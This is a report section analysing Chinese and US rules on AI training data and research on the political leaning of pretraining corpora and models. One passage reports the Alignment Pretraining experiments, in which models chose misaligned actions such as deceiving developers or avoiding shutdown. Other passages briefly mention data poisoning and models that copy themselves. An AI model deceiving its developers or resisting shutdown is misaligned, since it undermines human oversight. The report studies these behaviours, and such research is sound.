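The table compares the first two groups with what American and European developers usually filter out before training. The right-hand column is a rough judgement based on tools such as the C4 blocklist, Perspective and the Dolma classifier.

| On the Chinese list | In a typical Western filter? |
|---|---|
| Inciting subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system | No |
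| Endangering national security or interests, or harming the national image | Only narrow parts, such as text useful for making weapons |
| Inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability | No |
| Promoting terrorism or extremism | Often, if the text is violent or hateful |
| Promoting ethnic hatred | Yes |
| Promoting violence, obscenity or pornography | Yes |
| Spreading false and harmful information | Rarely |
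| Other content banned by law | Depends on the country |
| Discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender | Yes, if the text is abusive |
| Discrimination by age or health | Sometimes |
| Discrimination by region of origin or occupation | Rarely as a separate category |
| Other discrimination | Often includes sexual orientation, which the Chinese list does not name |

The third group covers commercial violations, such as copyright infringement and leaking trade secrets, and the fourth covers violations of personal rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy. In its note on the February 2024 document, CSET says some of the risks, including algorithmic bias and the disclosure of personal information, are widely recognized internationally, while others are specific to China's tightly censored internet.

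The clearest differences are in three of the eight political items, which are worded very broadly and make no exception for accurate reporting. The Lagos nurse's post about a hospital strike would probably pass, but a similar post about a strike in a Chinese hospital could count as undermining social stability or harming the national image.

The lists barely cover the most extreme dangers. The February 2024 document told developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons. The draft standard dropped that passage, and none of the 31 risks in the final version names these dangers. Bit Wise concludes that the standard is ultimately about political censorship. This seems right, since the keyword library and the bank of questions to refuse have to cover only the political and discrimination groups of risks.

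Most of these rules describe only what data must not contain, but draft rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, also described what it should contain. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the draft called for training datasets that are "consistent with socialist core values" and reflect excellent traditional Chinese culture. Geopolitechs doubts that companies could easily turn this into practical steps. This requirement is much harder to test than a 5% ceiling, because material such as a chemistry textbook neither expresses nor violates a value like patriotism.

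China's internet regulator and four other government bodies published the final rules on April 10, 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*), and they took effect on July 15. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees the draft as a significant expansion of Chinese regulation, from controlling content to preventing addiction and psychological harm. But controlling content remains part of the purpose. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) lists safeguarding national security among the aims of the final rules, along with protecting users.

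### A recommended standard with official tests behind it

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so GB/T 45654 is not legally binding in itself, but registration gives companies a strong reason to comply. Developers run the standard's tests themselves or choose an outside agency to run them. Bit Wise, writing about the 2024 draft, reports that almost none had used an agency. To register, companies have to submit their annotation rules, keyword list and test questions, and officials then run their own tests on the model before its release.

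Those tests may be harder than the published ones. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, says that provincial offices of the internet regulator often demand higher scores. It advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of the required 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of 95%. NetEase benefits if customers think compliance is difficult, but it also has experience with what officials accept.

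Official pre-release tests mostly cover a model's answers, so a company can pass them with good post-training and guardrails, whatever its training data contains. To check the training data, officials have to inspect records or the data itself. GB/T 45652 makes this easier by requiring developers to attach source information, such as a web address, to each document.

The rules also affect companies that build on someone else's model. The February 2024 document required them to use a foundation model registered in China, which some readers took as a ban on Meta's Llama. The draft standard removed that clause. A Chinese service may therefore be able to build on a model whose original training data went through American filters, as long as the finished service passes.

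### Enforcement in 2026

In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, began a campaign against AI services that had not registered, had weak content filters or failed to label AI-generated material. Wang (2026), in *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne*, reports that the first phase removed more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. Officials also took nine illegal open-source datasets offline. Removing the datasets is direct action against training data, but Wang does not name them or explain what was illegal about them.

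Companies changed their systems too. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking, and DeepSeek added tools for detecting anomalies when it collects and prepares data. DeepSeek's tools were meant to prevent manipulation such as data poisoning, in which someone plants text to make a model misbehave.

A second phase focused on false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar content and harm to minors. By September 2, authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The regulator said the companies behind the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of both training data and output. Xinhua is a state news agency reporting the regulator's account of its own success, and its article includes no measure of how the training data changed. Most of the figures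 count online posts and accounts, so they are weak evidence of what models learn.

Police inspections provide better evidence about data. On December 6, the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security announced that more than 60% of the AI companies inspected that year had problems with how they obtained, labeled or used training data (Faisal, 2026, *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms*). The inspectors looked at registered models and services, so many of these companies had presumably already submitted the required documents.

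The bureau did not say how many companies it had inspected or how it chose them. The problems were not necessarily political. In one case, according to Syzov (2026) in *Китайська поліція виявила проблеми з даними штучного інтелекту*, a leading developer had failed to supervise the qualifications and training of outsourced data labelers. The bureau also warned that public apps need their own registration and safety assessment even if the model behind them is already registered.

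### The industry's case for looser control of data

Chinese companies rarely challenge the aim of these rules in public, but some want the state to enforce them at a different stage. In an April 2024 article quoted by Bit Wise, Alibaba accepted three red lines for training data: national security, personal information and trade secrets. It argued that beyond those, "Excessive control at the input end should be avoided" to leave room for technical progress, and that regulators could rely more on restricting output and compensating people for harm. In a white paper, Alibaba also argued that much of the risk comes from users who deliberately provoke bad answers, so controlling what users enter is one of the most effective measures.

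Alibaba has an interest in using more data. Bit Wise notes that Chinese developers already struggle to find high-quality text free of pornography. Still, filtering experiments support part of Alibaba's argument. Strict filtering made Longpre and colleagues' models worse at recognizing toxicity, and removing whole medical documents left Rathi and Radford's model poor at telling which questions to refuse. If political text works the same way, heavy filtering could make it harder for a model to refuse the right questions and answer the others, as the Chinese tests require. This is only a reasonable guess, because neither experiment involved politics.

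The best reply to Alibaba concerns open-weight models, including many of its own. Users can remove safeguards added to these models after pretraining, so a government that wants its restrictions to last has good reason to control the training data. But even a model trained on well-filtered data can discuss a banned subject if the user pastes in an article about it, so a public chatbot would still need controls on its answers.

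### Doubts about enforcement

CSET thinks it is unclear how far China can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given the "cutthroat competition" between AI companies and how quickly they release models. It particularly highlights the detail added in the final version about keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless companies have permission to use them. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the requirements on copyright and tracing data were hard to enforce. L-Squared, an anonymous technology worker in Beijing, argues that companies may use data that breaks the rules and hide it from regulators.

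To verify compliance with the standard's 5% ceiling, an assessor reviews at least 10% of a company's records of its source checks. A company could therefore pass with records of careless checks or with invented records. Spot checks of the data are harder to fake, but only if the assessor sees the corpus the company actually used.

Outsiders have even less information. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found published safety results for 31 models, and only nine had results available by launch. For 813 models, it found no safety disclosure. The companies may have tested these models privately and shown the results to regulators, but the public cannot check whether a given model's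 training data met the standard.

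## The United States government's view: models it buys must be neutral

The United States federal government sets conditions on the models it buys, but the country has no national standard like China's for what a chatbot may learn. The Trump administration argues that some developers have deliberately built their social views into their models, and that officials who rely on such a model will get distorted facts. On this view, refusing to buy the model is like refusing any other faulty product, and the company can still sell it to other customers.

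President Trump argued that models the government buys must be neutral in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). He called "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) one of the most destructive ideologies in AI and gave three examples of models, without naming them. One changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers in pictures. Another refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

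### What went wrong with Gemini's pictures

The first example matches what Google's Gemini did in February 2024, when users who asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 got some Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google suspended the generation of pictures of people on February 22, a few weeks after introducing the feature. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes in a company blog post. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range is clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

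Google did not publish the exact mechanism, but it may have resembled the way OpenAI rewrote users' requests for DALL·E 3. If a system adds "of various ethnicities" to every request for a person, the image generator will follow the rewritten request regardless of the year the image is meant to depict.

Google blamed tuning, not the choice of training data, so a different filter would probably not have fixed the fault. Developers add such corrections partly because pictures on the web are skewed. OpenAI's unfiltered model, for example, produced pictures of chief executives who were mostly men. The episode is weak evidence of a problem in the training data, but good evidence that developers build social aims into models and that this can make the models wrong about history.

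### The two principles

The order tells agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in its outputs, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

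The White House told its budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing such judgements, for example by publishing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation). Read literally, the exception at the end of the principle's second sentence would let a developer openly instruct a model to favor one side, though the ban on manipulating answers has no such exception.

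The order applies to models that write text, so it does not directly cover image generators, even though two of its three examples involve pictures. It allows exceptions for national security systems. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the principles and failed to fix the problem, the vendor must pay for removing the model.

### What vendors have to disclose

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, turned the order into instructions for agencies on December 11, 2025. OMB's memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026),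 for instance, gave its contracting officers guidance in May. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, system or data (often called a "card"), user guides and a channel for complaints. Large developers already publish much of this. Depending on how it plans to use a model, an agency may also ask for:

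- anything the developer did in pretraining or post-training that affects factual accuracy
- system prompts, and the kinds of output that safety filters block
- any training outside the United States
- any changes made to comply with the rules of a government other than the US federal government
- the results and methods of the vendor's own tests for bias
- any controls that a reseller has added

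The fourth item would cover a model adapted to China's content rules, but also one adapted to a California law. OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable. A developer could well argue that its filters are sensitive too.

### How the procurement clause changed

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, so its terms affect much of the federal market. In 2026 it published two drafts of a clause on AI before issuing the final version, which took effect on October 19. The first draft was *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026). The law firm Venable quotes the key parts of the second draft in *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), and Will (2026) describes the final text in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

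| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort required | "Commercial efforts" | No such qualifier | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Neutrality | No favoring dogmas "such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | No favoring "ideological dogmas" | Requirement removed |
| Training | No mention of data selection | No embedding ideology through "training data selection" or other methods | Contractor must "design, train, and configure" the model for factual answers |
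| Government may suspend use | Until problems are fixed | Until problems are fixed | At any time |
| Cost of removing a model after termination | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Contractor pays | Contractor pays up to 25% of the order |

The June draft was stricter than the March one because it dropped the allowance for "commercial efforts" and listed specific methods of embedding ideology. The final clause is much milder. On a $2 million order, for example, it would cap a contractor's liability for removing the model at $500,000.

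But contractors must still provide documents about the principles on request, and the government may test models for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". The executive order still binds the agencies that use GSA's contracts. GSA issued the clause as a "deviation" from its regulations, which lets it apply the clause before formal rulemaking.

The Pentagon still applies both principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon told its buyers in an October 20 memo that compliance is mandatory. The memo came with three templates: a form for choosing what vendors must disclose, instructions to bidders, and contract wording. Military buyers can adapt these to the risk of each purchase. A company could therefore sign a GSA contract that does not mention neutrality and a Pentagon contract that requires it.

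### Whether the rules reach training data

No text in force specifies which documents a developer must keep or remove. The executive order regulates a model's outputs. A developer could presumably violate it by filtering out one party's arguments to slant the answers, but the violation would be the slanted answers, not the filtering. OMB's memo lets an agency ask about pretraining, but only to get information.

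Only the June draft expressly covered the choice of data, and GSA dropped that wording. The word "train" in the final clause is broad enough to include filtering, but the duty is only to make reasonable efforts toward accurate answers. Contractors must also report, within seven days, any material change that materially increases bias in a model's output. A new filter could trigger that duty if it made the next version materially more biased.

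The final clause also slightly favors developers who publish their data. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a "Fully Open Model" is one whose training data, code and parameters are all open to inspection. Contractors do not have to pass the clause's foreign-control rules down to the developers of such models, but this exemption does not cover developers who publish only their weights.

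The ban on "intentionally" encoding ideology, in the order and both drafts, would not cover most of the effects that critics of filters have measured, because nobody set out to remove African American English or favor rich schools' newspapers. It also would not cover a political leaning that a model picked up from the unfiltered web. But correcting such biases is always intentional, so a rule against deliberate changes can prevent developers from fixing them. For example, the order's description of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which could describe OpenAI's reweighting of pictures to undo its own filter's effect on women.

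### Whether anyone can guarantee neutrality

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, many of them critical. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that nobody can guarantee accuracy from a language model, which usually chooses its words partly at random and so can give different answers to the same question. It also argued that "neutral" and "nonpartisan" are too unclear to turn into technical measures.

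The point about guarantees is correct. If a model gives a slanted answer to one question in a thousand, a test of 1,000 questions has a 37% chance of finding none. But a buyer can allow for a failure rate, as the Chinese standard does. The vagueness is harder to fix, because a buyer can't measure the failure rate until someone decides which answers are slanted.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a right-wing think tank, does not believe the companies are confused. In NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump’s Proposed ‘Woke’ AI Ban*, he suggests asking whether an AI gives the same information as a textbook. That test works for facts such as the date of a battle, but Americans also disagree about what textbooks should say. Thayer concedes that the government needs to work out how to enforce neutrality.

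The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents smaller software companies, objected to the words "training data selection". It argued that every developer has to choose data, so the draft would put "virtually all LLMs in violation". This seems overstated, since the draft prohibited only choices meant to embed an ideology. A developer would probably have been safe if its quality filter dropped the Lagos nurse's post about a hospital strike for a low score, but might not have been if it dropped the post for siding with the strikers. The post would be missing from the training data in either case, so an inspector would have to find out why it was removed.

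Many contractors could not answer that question because they sell access to models that other companies trained. Palantir, a data analysis company, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's model does, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns* (2026). The "reasonable efforts" standard in the final clause largely addresses these complaints. GSA also removed the term "unbiased AI principles" from most of the clause. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, responded to that change with "Hallelujah", according to Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026).

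### Tests by vendors and tests by the government

OMB relies heavily on vendors to assess themselves. One test it suggests uses pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for a poem praising a Democratic senator, then one praising a Republican, and compare the results. The vendor picks the topics, writes the prompts and decides what counts as equal treatment, so it can easily choose pairs on which its model does well.

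There are two partial safeguards. OMB tells agencies to make the relevant disclosures "material" to payment, so a vendor that lies could face a suit under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover triple damages. GSA's clause lets the government run its own tests.

Companies dislike that second safeguard. Under the June draft, the government could keep its questions and methods secret unless it used the results to end a contract. The Association for Competitive Technology complained that a company might work hard to comply and still lose its contract because it had interpreted the principles differently from the government. But it accepted that publishing the exact questions would let developers train their models to pass. It proposed a general description of the tests, fixed when the contract begins, which seems a sensible compromise. The Business Software Alliance wanted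 the government to rely on widely accepted public benchmarks instead, which would be more predictable but easier to train for.

### Who decides what counts as a dogma

Critics also argue that calling DEI a dogma is itself a political judgement. The order names no other dogma, conservative or otherwise. It counts the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI in AI. Researchers study both, and Americans disagree about how much either explains. A model that describes the evidence for systemic racism might follow the order's first principle but, in an official's view, break the second.

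The administration can reply that DEI is only an example, which it chose because of real failures such as Gemini's. OMB and GSA later removed the term. But the order remains in force, and DEI is the only "ideological dogma" it names for officials who have to decide what counts as one.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, told NOTUS that "There is no such thing as unbiased AI" and that the rules are deliberately vague to give the administration power over companies. That intent is hard to prove, but vague terms do give officials such power. Four civil liberties and technology groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), asked GSA to delete the principles because they were ill-defined. Two of the four differ on the final clause: the Center for Democracy & Technology considers it less open to political misuse, while the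 Electronic Frontier Foundation still worries that "unsolicited ideological content" could mean whatever an official dislikes.

The administration's dispute with the AI company Anthropic makes this worry concrete. In contract talks with the Pentagon, Anthropic asked that its models not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and in February 2026 ordered agencies to stop using its products. The dispute was about how the military could use the models, not about slanted answers, so the administration can evidently apply "woke" to much more than violations of the order's two principles.

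The effects may extend beyond government purchases. Trump's order says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market, but in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement that would cover those models. The agency warned that a company would abuse consumers' trust by training a model to correct what the company sees as "historical injustices" when answering factual questions. Even without such a policy, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expects some developers who change a model for the government may not want to maintain a separate public version.

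## Do filters or the unfiltered web set a model's political leaning?

If the web itself leans one way politically and every common filter leaves that leaning roughly unchanged, the choice of filter matters much less than US procurement officials, the Chinese government and many critics of filters suppose. All of them have treated the choice of training data as shaping what a model says about politics.

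The best evidence for this view comes from *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* by Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025, revised 2026). They estimated how much left-leaning and right-leaning text several open corpora contain, then compared the positions in each corpus with the answers of a model trained on it. They chose three model families whose training data does not overlap, since similar results could otherwise have come from shared text. These were Olmo 3, Falcon 2 from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Pythia, an older research model.

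### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents

Ceron and colleagues took a random sample of 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each corpus, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. They prompted two language models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and Google's Gemma4-31B, to label each document as left, right or neutral, considering its partisan vocabulary, its political positions, and what it emphasized or left out. If one model labeled a document left or right and the other labeled it neutral, the researchers used the left or right label. If one labeled it left and the other right, they used Gemma's label.

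| Corpus | Use | Left | Right | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main stage of pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, later and more filtered stage | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
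| Pairs of better and worse answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every corpus, making up 62% to 72% of the political documents in the pretraining corpora and more than 80% in the post-training data. Several of the most common topics in Olmo 3's example answers concern stereotypes, discrimination and respectful replies, so some of the leaning in those answers may come from safety training rather than party politics.

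The classifier finds right-leaning text more reliably than left-leaning text. On 2,923 American news articles that people had labeled, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles and 59% of the left-leaning ones. On 145 political documents from Dolma, the figures were 89% and 81%. Correcting only for these missed documents would raise Dolma 3's left-to-right ratio from 1.77 to between 1.9 and 2.3, so the real imbalance may be larger than the table shows.

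False positives make the ratios less certain. The classifier labeled 14% of the neutral news articles as left or right. Its error rate on ordinary web pages must be much lower, because it labeled only 6% of Dolma 3 as political. But neutral pages are so common that even a 1% error rate would account for about a sixth of the documents labeled political. The test on Dolma documents did not measure this error rate, because it included no neutral documents.

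The labels also follow an American standard, which is not always fair. The prompt lists "death tax" as right-leaning and "estate tax" as left-leaning, although "estate tax" is the tax's legal name.

Ceron and colleagues also checked which news outlets the political documents came from. In the three corpora with web addresses, left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the documents from outlets whose leaning they knew. This is weaker support than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list (79%) counted as left-leaning, so a similar result could appear even if every outlet supplied the same number of documents. They also applied the check only to documents that the classifier had already labeled left or right.

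### Comparing the corpora with the models' answers

A ratio of documents does not show whether a model picks up the views in them. Ceron and colleagues therefore had another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge whether documents supported or opposed eight kinds of policy: environmental protection, social welfare, a liberal society, an open foreign policy, free markets, budget restraint, law and order, and limits on migration. A corpus's score on each issue is

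(supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents)

RefinedWeb, for example, had 839 documents in favor of environmental protection and 217 against, which gives a score of 0.59.

The team scored the models on 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. They worded each statement six ways, paired each wording with 12 sets of instructions, and sampled 30 answers per pairing, for 2,160 answers per statement.

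The four pretraining corpora had very similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.96. The average correlation between a model's answers and its training data was 0.88. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation largely preserves a corpus's broad political orientation and that models closely reflect it, though they caution that they have not shown causation.

The figure of 0.88 is less precise than it looks because each correlation rests on only eight issues. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is to convert the correlation *r* to

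*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

which has a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* points. For *r* = 0.88 and *n* = 8, *z* is 1.38 and the standard error is 0.45. Converting back gives a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.98, so a single correlation of 0.88 on eight issues could reflect anything from a moderate relationship to a nearly perfect one.

The correlation for Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb equals the average of the seven pairs. Averaging does not remove much of the uncertainty, because five of the seven pairs come from Olmo 3 at different stages of training. For Pythia and The Pile, the correlation was 0.66, with an interval of −0.09 to 0.93, so the true correlation could be zero. Pythia often failed to give a usable answer, which may explain the weak result.

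The way the issues are coded also raises the correlations. Support is the left-wing position on four of the eight issues, such as environmental protection, and the right-wing position on the other four, such as limits on migration. Any two left-leaning sources will therefore tend to have positive scores on the same four issues and negative scores on the other four. Suppose a corpus and a model each lean left by 0.3 on half of the issues and by 0.5 on the rest, but where the corpus leans further left is unrelated to where the model does. Their scores would still have a correlation of 0.94.

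At least some of the similarity between corpora is real. Scoring every issue from right to left still gives a correlation of 0.98 between the published counts for RefinedWeb and The Pile. It is unclear whether the match between corpora and models would hold up as well under this scoring.

Because the corpora are so similar, the correlation also cannot show that Falcon 2 got its views from RefinedWeb in particular. If RefinedWeb and The Pile contain nearly the same views, a model trained on one will match the other almost as well. The match could even have another cause, such as developers and web authors having similar opinions.

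### Whether the filter makes a difference

All four pretraining corpora had been through some selection, and the study did not include a sample of the raw web, so the corpora's shared leaning could come from the web or from something their filters have in common. Sorting a sample of raw Common Crawl pages in the same way would help separate these explanations.

The closest comparison is between Dolma and Dolmino, the earlier and later stages of Olmo's training data. In Olmo 3, the ratio of left to right was slightly lower in the more filtered stage, at 1.66 instead of 1.77. In Olmo 2, it was higher in the more filtered stage, at 3.12 instead of 2.75, based on counts in an appendix by Ceron and colleagues. The stages also differ in their sources, so filtering alone doesn't explain either change. But there is no sign that stricter filtering consistently moves a corpus to the left or right.

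Data choices still affect the size of the leaning. Across both generations of Olmo and the other two corpora, the left-leaning share of political documents ranges from 62% to 76%. The corpora also differ significantly in how strongly they favor an open foreign policy and oppose free markets. A government that wants a neutral model might care about these differences, even though every corpus leans in the same direction. Broad averages are also a poor guide to narrow subjects, where a few thousand pages, perhaps scripted by a government, could make up most of the training data.

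A filter could unintentionally change the political balance, because left-leaning and right-leaning documents often cover different subjects. In some of the corpora, pages about gender equality and affordable housing were common only among left-leaning documents, and pages about guns and taxation were common only among right-leaning ones. A quality classifier that gives low scores to pages about one of these subjects would remove more of one side's text.

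### Political leaning in C4

C4, the corpus with the obscenity blocklist, shows a similar pattern on social questions. In *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), researchers at three South Korean universities had a language model label text on 15 political topics from the viewpoints of several invented personas. C4's text leaned clearly left on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, but was fairly balanced on economic topics.

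The economic result differs from RefinedWeb's, where documents opposing free-market policies outnumbered those supporting them by nearly three to one. Both corpora come from Common Crawl, so either their filters or the researchers' methods must explain much of the difference. Until someone applies the same method to both corpora, the claim that filtered corpora lean left is better supported for social issues than for economic ones.

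C4 also shows that a filter's political effect is hard to infer from the text it keeps. Its blocklist removed many harmless pages that mentioned gay people, which might have reduced support for LGBTQ rights in the corpus. But it probably also removed hostile pages that used obscene insults, which would have had the opposite effect. The remaining text leans left, but without the same analysis of the deleted pages, nobody can tell whether the blocklist strengthened or weakened that leaning.

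The Korean researchers also compared the political positions in C4 with models' answers and tested the effect of fine-tuning. They report evidence that political bias in web text can spread to models. Fine-tuning a model on chosen text tests this more directly than a correlation does, but it does not show what would have happened if C4's developers had used another filter.

### Experiments that change the data

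Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) showed in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* that training on partisan text can shift a model's political leaning. They took two small models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and trained them further on six corpora, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning corpus each from news sites and Reddit. They then scored the models from −10 to 10 on a 62-statement political questionnaire. The models generally moved left after training on left-leaning text and right after training on right-leaning text.

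The largest change was in RoBERTa, whose score on social issues went from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal) after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most changes were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. These corpora were also chosen for their politics, whereas replacing one ordinary web corpus with another might change the left-leaning share of political text from 62% to 76%, so an ordinary filter probably has an even smaller effect.

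A model's political leaning may not simply match that of its training data. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) describes models trained repeatedly on politicians' tweets and on text that earlier versions had generated. Moderately left-leaning tweets produced text that leaned further left, and moderately right-leaning tweets also produced left-leaning text. When the tweets were extreme in either direction, the output was less extreme. Ordinary pretraining does not work this way, but the result suggests that the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may not be enough to predict a model's politics.

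The best test of adding text against removing it concerns a different kind of value. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, wanted to know whether models behave worse because they have read so much about dangerous AI. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters:

| Training data | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
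|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Each question described a situation and offered the model two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The filter, a blocklist, removed 9.3% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. The researchers replaced them with repeated documents from the rest of the corpus, so filtering left no model with less text to learn from. Filtering clearly reduced misaligned choices, but adding a small amount of the right text reduced them much more.

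The drop from 45% to 9% partly reflects very direct preparation, because the added documents described situations similar to those in the main questions, with about 2,800 documents per question on average. The held-out questions are a fairer test because the researchers wrote no documents for them, and the improvement there was almost as large. The improvement also largely survived post-training. When the researchers instructed the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

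Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run per version, and they measured behavior simply, with two-answer questions. They also didn't test politics. The web contains far more text about politics than about the choices of AI systems, so adding a similar amount of political text might have a weaker effect. But if politics works in the same way, a developer could probably change a model's leaning more by adding persuasive text than by filtering out the other side's. In their experiments, adding text only in the last 1% of training before post-training also worked well, so an inspector who examined only the main web corpus could miss the most important change.

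### Values that survive post-training

Later training may not correct a leaning from pretraining. One common method uses a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to score a chatbot's answers and is usually built from an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, those built on Llama tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

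The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. The gap narrowed early in training but then stopped shrinking. It largely disappeared with more than about 100,000 comparisons between answers. However, the gap was still large between two reward models that another team trained on over 630,000 comparisons, possibly because that team used a method designed to preserve more of the original model.

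This is good evidence that models already have preferences before later training begins. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of filters, because Llama and Gemma differ in many ways besides how their developers filtered the data. A preference for "freedom" over "love" also doesn't show a model's position on tax or migration.

Reward models can also acquire political leanings from text that has no obvious politics. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that reward models trained to prefer true statements to false ones leaned left, even though the researchers had excluded explicitly political content. Stylistic differences, such as how often statements contained "no" or "not", did not explain most of the leaning. If pretraining works similarly, counting political documents will miss part of the cause of a model's leaning.

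Other studies suggest that post-training has the larger effect. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked seven base models and their post-trained chat versions which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. Six of the base models were fairly neutral about China. On a scale where 0 is neutral, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 before post-training and +2.91 afterwards, which corresponds to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favor.

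The change in Qwen is striking, but "neutral" does not describe some of the base models well. The one least favorable to China preferred the other country by odds of about two to one. Another, from the French company Mistral, put almost no probability on either permitted answer, so its result means little. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that base models may have leanings that the study's questions did not reveal.

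Base models do show leanings on some other subjects. In the tests by Ceron and colleagues, Olmo 3's base model took the same side as its finished versions, but less strongly. According to *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026), the base versions of two Qwen 3 models were more accurate on economic questions when the correct answer favored government intervention than when it favored markets. The most recent models in that study tended to do better on the pro-market questions, so developers' choices can apparently change this pattern within a few generations.

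Most likely, pretraining gives a model a mild political leaning on many issues, and post-training can strengthen, weaken or reverse it. A finished chatbot's leaning is therefore poor evidence about the filter's effect.

### The closest tests of a filter

No published experiment appears to have trained the same model with and without a filter and then measured its political leaning. Longpre and colleagues trained models with and without quality and toxicity filters, but did not measure their political leaning.

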